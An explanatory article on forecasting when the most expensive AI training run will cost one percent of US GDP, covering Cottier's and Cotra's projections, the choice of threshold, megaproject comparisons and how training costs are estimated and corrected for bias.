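# Forecasting when the most expensive AI training run will cost one percent of GDP

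## What is being forecast, and in which units

Developers train a large artificial intelligence model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well on its training data. The cost of this computation has grown very fast, and forecasters extend that growth to estimate when a single training run will cost a given share of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). They usually use one percent of United States GDP, an amount equal to $233 billion in 2021.

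The best-known forecast is in Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Cottier projected that if costs keep growing as they did between 2009 and 2022, the most expensive run will pass one percent of US GDP in 2032, with a 90 percent chance that the date falls between 2031 and 2036. His best guess was 2040, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062, which allows for slower future growth and for errors that had probably made the cost estimates too low.

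The same person made both forecasts from the same dataset and for the same threshold, yet the two dates are eight years apart, and the late ends of their intervals are 26 years apart. Better records of past costs would not close this gap, because the forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about future growth.

Cottier took the one percent figure from Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford enough computation to train "transformative" AI, a model with an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra estimated the computation required by comparison with the human brain and with evolution (the "biological anchors"), then projected changes in algorithms, computing prices and developers' willingness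 to spend. Forecasts of the one percent date grew out of the spending projection. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives Cotra's spending assumptions as a $1 billion run in 2025, spending that doubles about every two years afterwards, and a ceiling near one percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra used these assumptions to forecast transformative AI, while Cottier estimated the costs of 124 past systems in order to forecast spending itself.

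### One run, not a budget

The forecast covers only the amortised compute cost of the most expensive final training run to date.

A final training run is the run of computation that produces the model a developer releases. Epoch AI's analysis of spending at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, excludes the trial runs made beforehand, or "derisking runs". Sources differ on where the final run ends. After the main stage of training, developers train the model further to follow instructions or to reason at length, which is called post-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count post-training as part of the final run, while Cottier excluded at least the fine-tuning that adapts a model to a specific application.

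Chips can be reused after a training run, so amortised compute cost covers only the part of their purchase price that the run uses up, plus energy where the estimate includes it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the amortised cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million including energy, and the purchase price of the hardware used to train it at $800 million.

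The forecast also tracks the record cost of a training run, not the average, and a record can stand for years. By Cottier's estimates, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, cost $1.5 million to train, and no system in the dataset cost more for about four years. The dataset includes only publicly known systems, but Cotra thought the most expensive run at any given time would probably be for an unreleased one, as Hadshar notes. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed the run for Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, which may reflect limited disclosure by developers more than the actual size of newer runs.

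All this leaves out most of what a developer spends:

- Experiments, failed runs and models that never come out. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run. Company-wide figures point to a bigger multiple. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute (all the computation it used for research and training) in 2024, with 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. Those shares cover everything a company investigates, though, and not only the work behind one model.
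- Staff. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, came to between 29 and 49 percent of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.
- Collecting and preparing the training data.
- Serving users. Running finished models for customers cost OpenAI about $1.8 billion in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, against $5 billion for R&D compute.
- Maintenance, operations and the data centre building itself.

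Company budgets and industry totals are larger still, and are easy to mistake for the cost of a single training run. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for the year, as Epoch AI reports elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that capital expenditure on AI across the whole industry, mostly on chips and data centres, is approaching $1 trillion a year. That is about four times the $233 billion threshold, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the forecast date has already passed. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive known run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure would have to grow more than two-hundredfold to reach the threshold.

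A company's compute budget can grow while its final training runs get smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A growing budget is therefore fairly weak evidence about the size of the biggest run.

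### Why anyone wants the date

Dollar cost shows who can afford to train a frontier model, meaning one of the largest of its time. The number of arithmetic operations, the usual measure of computation, is not enough to work this out, because the price of an operation keeps falling. Cottier wanted dollar figures partly to learn which developers could pay for transformative AI, and so who might build it first. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could pay. They thought a handful of developers might find it easier to coordinate on responsible development, but that the public would have less oversight of them.

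The amortised cost is a little misleading as a measure of what a newcomer must spend, because a newcomer who cannot rent enough chips has to buy them before the run starts. For GPT-4, the purchase price was $800 million and the amortised cost was $40 million. Cottier and colleagues recommend using the purchase price to assess barriers to entry and the amortised cost to assess the economics of training and running models over time.

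The date also bears on how long training compute for frontier models can keep growing at its recent pace. A developer can increase a run's compute by spending more or by buying chips that do more per dollar, and the two growth factors multiply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first factor by the second implies that spending per run has grown about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports.

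Higher spending has thus supplied most of the growth in computation, and the size of the economy limits how far spending can rise. If developers stopped raising it, the computation in a run would grow only as fast as chips improve. A tenfold increase, which takes about 17 months at the recent pace, would then take nearly six years. Nobody knows at what level spending will stop rising, as Cottier acknowledged, but the crossing date (when the forecast cost reaches the threshold) gives a rough idea of when there will no longer be enough money to sustain the fast growth.

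### Orders of magnitude

Percentages are awkward for growth this fast, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. The number of OOM between two costs is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. For example, $1 million and $1 billion are three OOM apart, and a doubling is about 0.3 OOM. Cottier began the 2032 forecast from Minerva, a 2022 Google language model with an estimated training cost of $3.27 million. The $233 billion threshold is about 71,000 times that cost, or a little under five OOM higher.

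A cost that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of the line is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. If the slope is *g*, the cost is multiplied by 10^*g* each year and doubles every 0.301/*g* years.

| OOM per year | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 36 months | 10 years |
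| 0.2 | 1.58 | 18 months | 5 years |
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.38 | 2.40 | 9.5 months | 2.6 years |
| 0.49 | 3.09 | 7.4 months | 2.0 years |

All five rates come from the forecasts and the studies behind them. Cottier measured past growth at 0.49 OOM per year and used that rate for the 2032 date. The 2040 date is based on 0.2 OOM per year, with a 90 percent interval of 0.1 to 0.3. Cottier and colleagues later measured 0.38, looking only at models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out.

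Small differences in the left-hand column compound into large differences in cost. Over ten years, growth of 0.2 OOM per year multiplies a cost by 100, while growth of 0.49 OOM per year multiplies it by almost 80,000.

The table also shows how much an error in the starting cost shifts the crossing date. An error of a factor of two shifts it by one doubling time, which is about seven months if costs grow at 0.49 OOM per year and a year and a half if they grow at 0.2. The choice of cost definition can shift the date more. For GPT-4, the hardware's purchase price was 20 times the amortised cost, a difference of 1.3 OOM. Starting from the purchase price instead of the amortised cost would make the forecast date 2.7 years earlier at the faster growth rate and 6.5 years earlier at the slower one.

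### The steps of the forecast

With everything in OOM, the core of the procedure is one line of arithmetic:

crossing date = starting date + (gap ÷ growth rate)

The forecaster first chooses the threshold, here one percent of US GDP, and estimates the starting cost, which is the cost of the most expensive run when the forecast begins. The gap is the difference between the two in orders of magnitude (OOM). A trend line through past costs gives the growth rate. Dividing the gap by that rate gives the time until costs cross the threshold if growth never changes, and adding that time to the start date gives the naive extrapolation. The forecaster then judges whether growth will slow. If so, they use a lower rate in the same formula, usually with a starting cost corrected for estimation bias, which is error that pushes the estimates in one direction on average. Slower growth makes the date later,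 and a higher starting cost makes it earlier. Because the rate and the starting cost are uncertain, the forecast becomes a range of dates. Several years have passed since the first of these forecasts, so the forecaster can also compare the costs they implied with the costs of the runs developers have since carried out, and correct the starting cost or the growth rate.

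## Choosing the threshold: why one percent of GDP

The one percent figure began as a cap in Cotra's spending projection. The projection needed a cap because if the cost of the largest run keeps doubling every few years, it eventually exceeds the economy's entire output. Cotra assumed that once spending reached the cap, it would grow only as fast as the largest country's GDP, roughly 3 percent a year.

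In the passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra argued for one percent by analogy with two American megaprojects. Cotra put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and that of the Apollo programme at about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. A training run at one percent would cost less than either, and Cotra thought the prospect of transformative AI would give developers an enormous incentive to pay for it.

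Cotra also estimated how much a company could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion in cash. Large technology companies had market values about ten times their cash, and Cotra thought one of them might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. An AI project could therefore cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2040. But that money would also have to cover staff, data and experiments, and Cotra guessed that the total would be 2 to 10 times the cost of computation for the final run. That left about $100 billion for the run itself, less than half of one percent of US GDP in 2021, so the case for going as high as one percent depends on the megaprojects.

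### Checking the megaprojects

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives a lower figure of 0.4 percent of GDP for both Manhattan and Apollo in their peak years. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when artificial general intelligence is close enough for a crash programme, uses the same figure for both.

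Cotra's figure for the Manhattan Project, a total of 1.7 percent over five years, is roughly compatible with this. It averages 0.34 percent a year, which is a little high for a project whose spending rose and fell quickly and peaked at 0.4 percent.

The Apollo figure is harder to reconcile. Cotra's 3.6 percent over four years averages 0.9 percent a year, more than twice the peak of 0.4 percent that the Congressional Research Service reports. Apollo received $3.0 billion in the 1966 fiscal year and $19.4 billion over its full 14 years. If $3.0 billion was 0.4 percent of GDP, then $19.4 billion was about 2.6 percent, which is less than Cotra's figure for four years. Cotra may have counted all of NASA's spending rather than Apollo alone. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put NASA's total budget at about 0.8 percent of GDP at the peak of Apollo, close to Cotra's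 yearly average.

Correcting the Apollo figure would not change the argument much, because one percent would still be below the programme's total cost. A bigger problem is that the megaproject figures include all of each project's spending, while the forecast covers only the amortised compute cost of one run. Cotra's own multiplier implies that a run costing one percent of GDP would belong to a project costing 2 to 10 percent of GDP, and only the bottom of that range is comparable to Apollo's cost.

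Amortisation widens the difference. Berg and Ho worked out what the US could train if it spent $244 billion a year on AI for three years, matching NASA's peak share of GDP. They assumed that 80 percent of the money, about $590 billion in all, went on hardware, and that all the hardware was then used for a single 100-day run. The run would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Because 100 days is a small part of a chip's life, the run would use up only about $80 billion of the hardware's value if the hardware lasts two years, as Cottier assumed, or about $40 billion if it lasts four. That is 0.13 to 0.26 percent of GDP, at most about a quarter of the threshold.

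By the same calculation in reverse, a 100-day run that cost one percent of GDP would need chips and equipment worth between 7 and 15 percent of GDP. A longer run would need less, but some participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar analysed thought there was general agreement that runs of more than a few months are unwise.

If the megaprojects are the right guide, this makes one percent look too high as a ceiling. The main reason for doubt is that developers don't buy chips for just one run. A company with an enormous stock of hardware for serving customers could divert it to training for three months. Customers would already have paid for much of that hardware, a source of funding that neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo had.

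### A ceiling or a marker

It matters a lot whether one percent of GDP is a ceiling on spending or only a marker of its size, because a ceiling would keep later runs from costing a larger share of GDP.

If one percent of GDP is a ceiling, spending on the largest run can then grow only as fast as GDP. At Cotra's figure of 3 percent a year, or 0.013 orders of magnitude, the cost of that run would take 23 years to double. Growth in computation would then depend almost entirely on better chips, and developers would have to get the rest of their progress from better algorithms.

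If one percent of GDP is a ceiling, spending will probably start to slow before reaching it, as companies find it harder to raise each additional billion. The naive date of 2032 would then be the latest year by which the historical trend must have broken, not a prediction that anyone will carry out a $233 billion run that year.

If one percent is only a marker, spending could grow past it without slowing and reach 2 or 3 percent. The date would still be useful for knowing when a single run will take up resources on the scale of the largest national projects, but not for predicting when growth in computation will slow down.

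Cottier used the figure as both a marker and a ceiling. He wrote that he was "highly uncertain about the true limits to spending", and he chose one percent as a marker because it at least seemed an important threshold for the extent of global investment in AI. But when he chose a growth rate for his best guess, he treated one percent as a ceiling and asked how soon spending could plausibly reach it. The 2040 date, unlike the 2032 date, therefore depends partly on the true limit being somewhere near one percent.

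Cottier checked the ceiling against Alphabet's 2021 revenue of $257.6 billion, rounding one percent of US GDP to $200 billion. Alphabet could just about have covered that from a year's revenue, but he thought it implausible that the company would spend most of its revenue on a single run. He concluded that spending at this level was not plausible at the time but very plausible ten or more years later.

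This is a fairly weak test, because most of a company's revenue goes toward running the company. The money available for a training run is much smaller unless investors or lenders add to it. Still, the comparison shows that $200 billion was within an order of magnitude of what one company could pay, which would not have been true of 10 or 20 percent of GDP.

Hadshar reports several arguments for a limit above or below one percent, made by forecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had to estimate the cost of the largest AI experiment up to 2050. Some thought a government or group of governments might launch a megaproject, or that AI might speed up the economy so much that the ceiling could become arbitrarily high. Others thought developers might build AI from many separately trained parts, so total spending could grow a great deal while each run stayed small.

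The Manhattan Project also shows the risk of fixing a limit in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project cost $2.2 billion, 15 times as much (1.2 OOM). Anyone who had inferred the government's willingness to pay from the first budget would have underestimated it by more than the factor of 10 between 0.1 and 1 percent of GDP.

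### Which GDP and which dollars

The forecaster has to choose a country, a year and a way of handling inflation before converting "one percent of GDP" into dollars.

Cottier used a fixed threshold of $233 billion, which is one percent of 2021 US GDP ($23.32 trillion), whereas Cotra's ceiling rises with the economy. A fixed threshold is simpler, but it becomes a less accurate measure of one percent of GDP each year.

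The threshold would now be about $325 billion. The conversions in Berg and Ho imply a US GDP of about $30.5 trillion in mid-2025, one percent of which is $305 billion. The $325 billion figure assumes that growth and inflation together have added about 5 percent a year since then. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports real growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second.

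Part of the increase from $233 billion is inflation, which doesn't change how large a run is relative to the economy. Cottier excluded inflation by forecasting when inflation-adjusted costs would pass $233 billion. His cost estimates are in 2020 dollars and his threshold is in 2021 dollars, but prices rose by less than 5 percent between the two years, so the mismatch moves the date by a few weeks at most.

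Comparing unadjusted future costs with a fixed threshold would cause a larger error. Ten years of 3 percent inflation raise prices by about a third, or 0.13 OOM. The forecast would then put the crossing three months too early if costs grow at 0.49 OOM per year, and eight months too early if they grow at 0.2. Dividing the cost of a run by the same year's GDP, with both in that year's dollars, is the easiest way to avoid this error because inflation cancels out.

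One percent of world GDP would be a much higher threshold, just over $1 trillion today. It is a less plausible ceiling than one percent of US GDP, even though the largest technology companies sell and raise money worldwide, because no institution can direct the world's resources as a government can direct a country's. The megaprojects were also national, so a forecaster using world GDP would have to convert their shares before using them as precedents.

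### One run and the whole industry

AI companies' combined capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of US GDP and almost 1 percent of world GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The most expensive known training run still costs far less than the one percent threshold.

The difference is so large because many companies share the hardware, and each uses only a small part of its share for final training runs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI hardware, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five developers with the most computation together probably used less than half. The rest went to things like recommendation systems, smaller developers and models that other companies run for their own customers. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.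 Even if they took a tenth of its entire $50 billion compute budget for 2026, all of that year's final runs together would cost $5 billion, or about 1.5 percent of the current threshold.

Investment booms may be a better comparison than the megaprojects for the industry's 3 percent. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were responses to a foreign threat, each had one clear goal, and the government was the only customer. The Congressional Research Service contrasted them with energy research, which has to produce something private buyers want. Most AI investment is like energy research in this respect, because companies are spending the money and expect to earn it back.

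*Just how much are we spending on AI?*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, gives shares of US GDP for earlier booms and public works: 6.0 percent for railroads in 1870, 2.0 percent for interstate highways in 1964 and 1.2 percent for telecommunications in 2000. It puts AI infrastructure at 1.6 percent, based on an earlier estimate of $500 billion. As blog post figures, these are best treated as approximate. Epoch AI's figure for AI spending in 2026 is 3 percent, which is above the telecommunications and highway peaks and about half the railroad peak. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's relative size, because Epoch AI's figure divides worldwide spending by US GDP, while the earlier figures are for American projects.

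These booms suggest that an industry could invest several percent of GDP for a time, but they are weaker evidence that a single run could cost one percent. The railroad figure covers a whole network, and no single line cost close to 6 percent of GDP. If total AI investment levelled off at that share of US GDP, a developer would need hardware worth one to two and a half years of the entire industry's spending for a 100-day run costing one percent of GDP.

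### How much the choice matters

One percent is a round number, and the evidence does not single it out. The threshold would be 0.4 percent if based on the megaprojects' peak years, 2 or 3 percent if based on their total costs, and less than 0.5 percent if based on Cotra's estimate of what a company could raise. A more principled method would be to estimate the profit that a developer could expect from transformative AI and calculate how much it would be worth investing to get it. But nobody has good estimates of that profit, so this method would require several guesses about markets instead of one about spending.

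The practical reply to the objection is that the forecast is not very sensitive to the threshold, because the threshold enters the formula as a logarithm. The table shows how far other thresholds would move the date, at Cottier's historical growth rate and at the slower rate he uses for his best guess.

| Threshold | Dollars | Shift at 0.49 OOM per year | Shift at 0.2 OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
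| 0.1% of US GDP, 2021 | $23 billion | 2.0 years earlier | 5.0 years earlier |
| 0.4% of US GDP, 2021 | $93 billion | 0.8 years earlier | 2.0 years earlier |
| 1% of US GDP, 2021 | $233 billion | none | none |
| 1% of US GDP, late 2026 | about $325 billion | 0.3 years later | 0.7 years later |
| 3% of US GDP, 2021 | $700 billion | 1.0 year later | 2.4 years later |
| 1% of world GDP, 2026 | just over $1 trillion | 1.3 years later | 3.2 years later |

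If growth continues unchanged at the faster rate, the choice of threshold hardly matters, because even a threshold of 100 percent of GDP would push the forecast back only four years from 2032. The choice matters more at the slower rate. A threshold of 0.1 percent would move the best guess from 2040 to about 2035, and a threshold of 3 percent would move it to 2042.

A forecast of when a run will cost 0.1 percent of GDP is easier to check. The cost of the most expensive known run would have to grow more than twentyfold to reach $23 billion, instead of more than two-hundredfold, so the forecast depends less on growth in the distant future. It is also more precise, because with growth anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude per year, the last tenfold increase before one percent takes between 3.3 and 10 years. Leaving it out removes nearly seven years of uncertainty. But crossing 0.1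 percent would reveal little about the limits of spending. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is already twice that amount, so one large company could pay for such a run without help from a government.

A 3 percent threshold is a safer ceiling because spending is less likely to exceed it, but the forecaster has to extrapolate further to reach it. A 100-day run at that level would need hardware worth between 22 and 44 percent of a year's GDP. That is hard to imagine unless AI had already made the economy much larger, in which case a fixed threshold based on 2021 GDP would be less than 3 percent of GDP at the time of the run.

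## Estimating the cost of the most expensive run and correcting it for bias

Because developers rarely publish what a training run cost, forecasters have to estimate it from the amount of computation used and the price of the chips. Both figures are usually estimates themselves, so the result can easily be several times too high or too low.

### From computation to dollars

If a developer says how many chips it used and for how long, the calculation is simple. Chips have a limited useful life, and the run uses up a share of their purchase price equal to the share of that life it takes:

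hardware cost = number of chips × price per chip × (training time ÷ useful life)

For example, suppose a run occupies 1,000 chips for 73 days, and each chip costs $10,000 and lasts two years. The run uses up a tenth of the chips' value, so it costs $1 million.

Developers often leave out the number of chips or the training time, but researchers can estimate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. In his 2023 report for Epoch AI, Cottier therefore started from operations:

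hardware cost = training compute ÷ operations per dollar

operations per dollar = (peak speed of the chip ÷ price of the chip) × utilisation × useful life

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Cottier assumed 35 percent for every system, halfway between a rule of thumb of 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other models. He also assumed that every chip lasts two years. Cotra had used the same two figures.

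AlphaGo Zero's training, for example, took roughly 3.3 × 10^23 operations. In 2017, a typical chip performed about 10 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price. Over two years (63 million seconds) at 35 percent utilisation, a dollar therefore bought about 2.2 × 10^17 operations, which gives an estimated training cost of $1.5 million.

Any error in the assumptions causes an error in the estimated cost. If chips last four years instead of two, the estimate halves. If utilisation is 20 percent, which is about what OpenAI achieved with its 2020 language model GPT-3, the estimate rises by a factor of 1.75.

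Cottier found the price of computation in two ways. The first took the price from a trend line through 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers train on, at the date each system came out. The second took the price of the GPU the developer actually used. The first method covered all 124 systems, but the second covered only the 48 that ran on Nvidia chips.

Using actual prices instead of trend prices made the cost estimates about twice as high on average. The estimate for GPT-3 rose from $700,000 to $1.1 million, and the estimate for Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model, rose from $2.1 million to $3.0 million. The trend line includes consumer graphics cards, but developers mostly train large models on data-centre GPUs, which delivered about 2.5 times less computation per dollar than the trend. Cottier thought Nvidia was charging a large premium for these GPUs. Data-centre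 GPUs also exchange data with each other faster, which is valuable in a large run but isn't measured by a count of operations.

For individual systems, Cottier trusted actual prices more than trend prices, but he had no actual prices for the systems that mattered most. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, PaLM and Minerva (which Google built from PaLM, a 2022 language model) on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips, which it does not sell. The 2032 forecast therefore starts from a trend-price estimate of $3.27 million for Minerva. By Cottier's comparison, that estimate is probably too low by a factor of two before any other correction.

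### Amortised, rental and purchase cost

People who quote the cost of a training run may mean the amortised cost, the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider, or the price of buying the whole cluster.

A rental price includes energy, maintenance and the provider's profit, so it is usually an upper bound on the cost to a developer that owns its chips. Cottier and colleagues (2024) found that rental estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones on average. They used the discounted price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested from cloud providers suggested that developers can negotiate prices well below list.

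The gap between estimates based on rental prices and those based on depreciation plus electricity has since closed in at least one important case. Epoch AI used both methods to estimate the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 and got $490 million each time. The purchase price of the hardware is still far higher. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus, the supercomputer used to train Grok 4, contained over $7 billion of hardware in June 2025, though the run may not have used all of it.

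| Meaning of cost | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware plus energy | $40 million | $490 million |
| Cloud rental | about $80 million, at the average ratio | $490 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million | perhaps $7 billion |

A forecaster can use any of these as long as the starting cost and the threshold are defined the same way. The risk is treating a purchase price from a news story as the cost of a run.

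### Why other estimates ran higher

Cottier compared three of his estimates with figures that other people had published, and his were much lower every time.

For GPT-3, the cloud company Lambda had calculated a cost of $4.6 million, while Cottier estimated $1.1 million. Lambda assumed 25 percent utilisation and used its own rental price of $1.50 an hour for each GPU. Cottier assumed 35 percent utilisation and spread a purchase price of about $9,000 over two years, which comes to $0.52 an hour. Together, these differences produce a factor of four, which is nearly the whole gap, mostly because Lambda measured the cost of renting GPUs and Cottier measured the cost of buying them.

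The gap between the estimates for PaLM is harder to explain. Cottier estimated that training it cost $3.2 million, while three outside estimates based on rental prices were $9.2 million, $17 million and $23.1 million. Google Cloud offered a 55 percent discount to customers who rented TPUs for three years, and presumably still made a profit, so Google's own cost must have been at least 55 percent below the list price. But the discount only lowers the highest estimate to $10.4 million, which is still more than three times Cottier's figure.

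The disagreement is widest for AlphaGo Zero, where an outside estimate of $35 million was 23 times Cottier's. Nearly all of the $35 million was for TPUs at $6.50 an hour, when a GPU cost $0.31 an hour. In 2017, *Wired* also reported, citing DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that the hardware had cost as much as $35 million. Cottier read this as the price of buying the chips, which DeepMind had probably also used for other work. He still concluded that the run probably cost at least $17 million. If so, it cost more than he estimated for Minerva, which came five years later.

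Later evidence supports a lower figure. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a first-generation TPU cost Google about $5,500, based on the manufacturing cost of a comparable chip and the price of an equivalent GPU. Adding their allowances for servers and networking brings this to about $11,000, or $0.63 an hour over two years. This hourly cost is a tenth of the rental price in the outside estimate, so using it would reduce the $35 million figure to about $3.5 million. The TPU figure is very uncertain, but $3.5 million is much closer to Cottier's original estimate than to his revised one.

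### Correcting for bias, item by item

Cottier then listed the ways his actual-price estimates could be biased and assigned each a correction factor. A factor below one means the true cost is lower than the estimate.

| Source of error | Reasoning | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated discounts | Large buyers pay half the reported price, which affects 77 percent of systems | 0.61 |
| Falling chip prices | A chip's price has dropped 25 percent by the time a typical system using it comes out | 0.75 |
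| Cloud margins | A fifth of systems ran on rented chips, at three times the cost | 1.4 |
| Energy | Electricity adds about 20 percent to the hardware cost | 1.2 |
| Networking and other equipment | A guess, based on the energy figure | 1.2 |

The correction factors for discounts and falling prices multiply to 0.46, and the other three multiply to 2.0. Together they multiply the estimate by 0.92, so the errors almost cancel. This surprised Cottier, who wrote that he had not adjusted the numbers to make it happen.

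The numbers vary a lot in quality. The energy figure comes from a measurement of only one system. Training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, which cost $167,000 at average US prices, or 15 to 24 percent of the hardware cost. The 25 percent fall in chip prices is the average of two very different estimates. If old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve, their price falls 43 percent in two years. But the prices of six Nvidia chips that Cottier looked at had fallen by only 7 percent on average, and one had risen by 20 percent. The discount for large buyers and the networking figure are guesses.

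The networking guess was much too low, judging by the 2024 study. Cottier and colleagues found that the AI chips make up only 44 percent of the amortised cost of hardware and energy. The rest of the server makes up 29 percent, the network connecting the servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent. The equipment around the chips therefore costs slightly more than the chips, whereas Cottier had assumed it cost a fifth as much. The energy figure was about right, since 9 percent is about a fifth of 44.

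With these shares, the total cost is about 2.3 times the cost of the chips alone, rather than the 1.44 times implied by Cottier's two factors of 1.2. If 2.3 replaces 1.44 in his calculation and nothing else changes, the true cost comes out at about 1.5 times the estimate, so the errors no longer cancel.

These factors are averages over the whole dataset, but the forecast needs a correction for one unusual run. A company that trains a record-breaking model on its own chips pays no cloud margin and very likely gets the bulk discount. For such a run, the factors would be 0.5 for the discount, 0.75 for falling prices and 2.3 for energy and other equipment. These multiply to about 0.86, so the errors again roughly cancel. This calculation doesn't fit Google's TPUs well, because Google doesn't pay a retail price for them.

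### The second doubling

Because the biases nearly cancelled, Cottier took the actual-price estimates to be right on average. This was his independent impression, meaning the conclusion he drew from the evidence before giving any weight to other people's opinions. Trend-price estimates such as Minerva's were too low by a factor of two.

For his all-things-considered view, which gives weight to other people's opinions, he doubled the costs again. He based this second doubling on PaLM. He took the highest outside estimate of its cost, applied the 55 percent discount to get $10.4 million, and divided by $6.4 million, which is twice his own trend-price estimate. The result was 1.6, which he rounded up to 2 because the calculation was so rough.

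This is thin support for doubling every cost in the dataset, because it depends on one model and on choosing the highest of three estimates. The $17 million estimate would have given a factor of 1.2 by the same method, which rounds to no correction. Rounding also makes the correction larger than the evidence supports, since quadrupling PaLM's $3.2 million gives $12.8 million, more than any of the outside estimates after the discount.

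Still, some upward correction was reasonable, because the outside estimates used details of the actual training run that Cottier's method ignored, and the discount explained only part of the gap. The later finding about servers and networking may explain much of the rest, since it implies a factor of 1.5 for the average system, close to the 1.6 that Cottier calculated before rounding.

### Bias and scatter

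Correcting for bias moves the central estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate for any one system precise. Some developers use their chips more efficiently than others, pay less for them, or keep them longer. These differences put some true costs above the estimates and others below, without a consistent bias in either direction.

To estimate the uncertainty, Cottier put a 90 percent interval on each input. The intervals ran from half to double his figure for chip price and training compute, from one to four years for chip lifetime, and from 10 to 60 percent for utilisation. If every input were at the expensive end of its interval, the true cost would be 28 times the estimate. That is very unlikely, so he drew 10,000 random combinations and found that 90 percent of them fell between 0.2 and 5 times the central estimate. The second doubling moves that interval to between 0.4 and 10 times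 the actual-price estimate.

Errors in the cost estimates affect the starting cost more than the growth rate. Bias that multiplies every cost by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, and scatter largely averages out when a trend line is fitted to 124 systems. But the starting cost comes from a single system, so both errors affect it in full. A fivefold error in the starting cost is 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM), or three and a half years of growth at the slower rate of 0.2 OOM per year.

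The highest estimate also probably understates the cost of the most expensive run when several runs have similar estimated costs and each may have cost several times more or less than its estimate.

### From $60 million to $380 million

Cottier's best-guess forecast begins in 2025, two years after he wrote it, so he had to project the cost of the most expensive run at the start of that year. Minerva came out in mid-2022 and cost $3.27 million. Growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude per year for two and a half years multiplies that cost by about 18, which gives about $60 million.

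This was far below what others had assumed. Cotra's figure for 2025 was $1 billion. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended a trend in which computation doubled every 3.4 months and estimated that the largest run would cost $450 million by the end of 2021. No known system had cost close to that much, and Cottier was 70 percent confident that the true record for 2021 was less than a tenth of that estimate. Lohn and Musser told him that they had mainly wanted to show that the trend could not last. The exact starting cost hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters much more for forecasting the date.

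Doubling the $60 million estimate once to correct for bias should give $120 million for the independent impression, and doubling it twice should give $240 million for the all-things-considered view. But Cottier's published starting costs are $200 million and $380 million, each about 1.6 times as large, and the published steps do not explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that the higher figures are means, not medians. Cottier ran these calculations in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that works with probability distributions. A cost estimate that could be off by a factor of five in either direction has a lopsided distribution, because the high values are much further from the median in dollars than the low ones. If the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve and the 90 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 5 times the median, the mean is 1.6 times the median.

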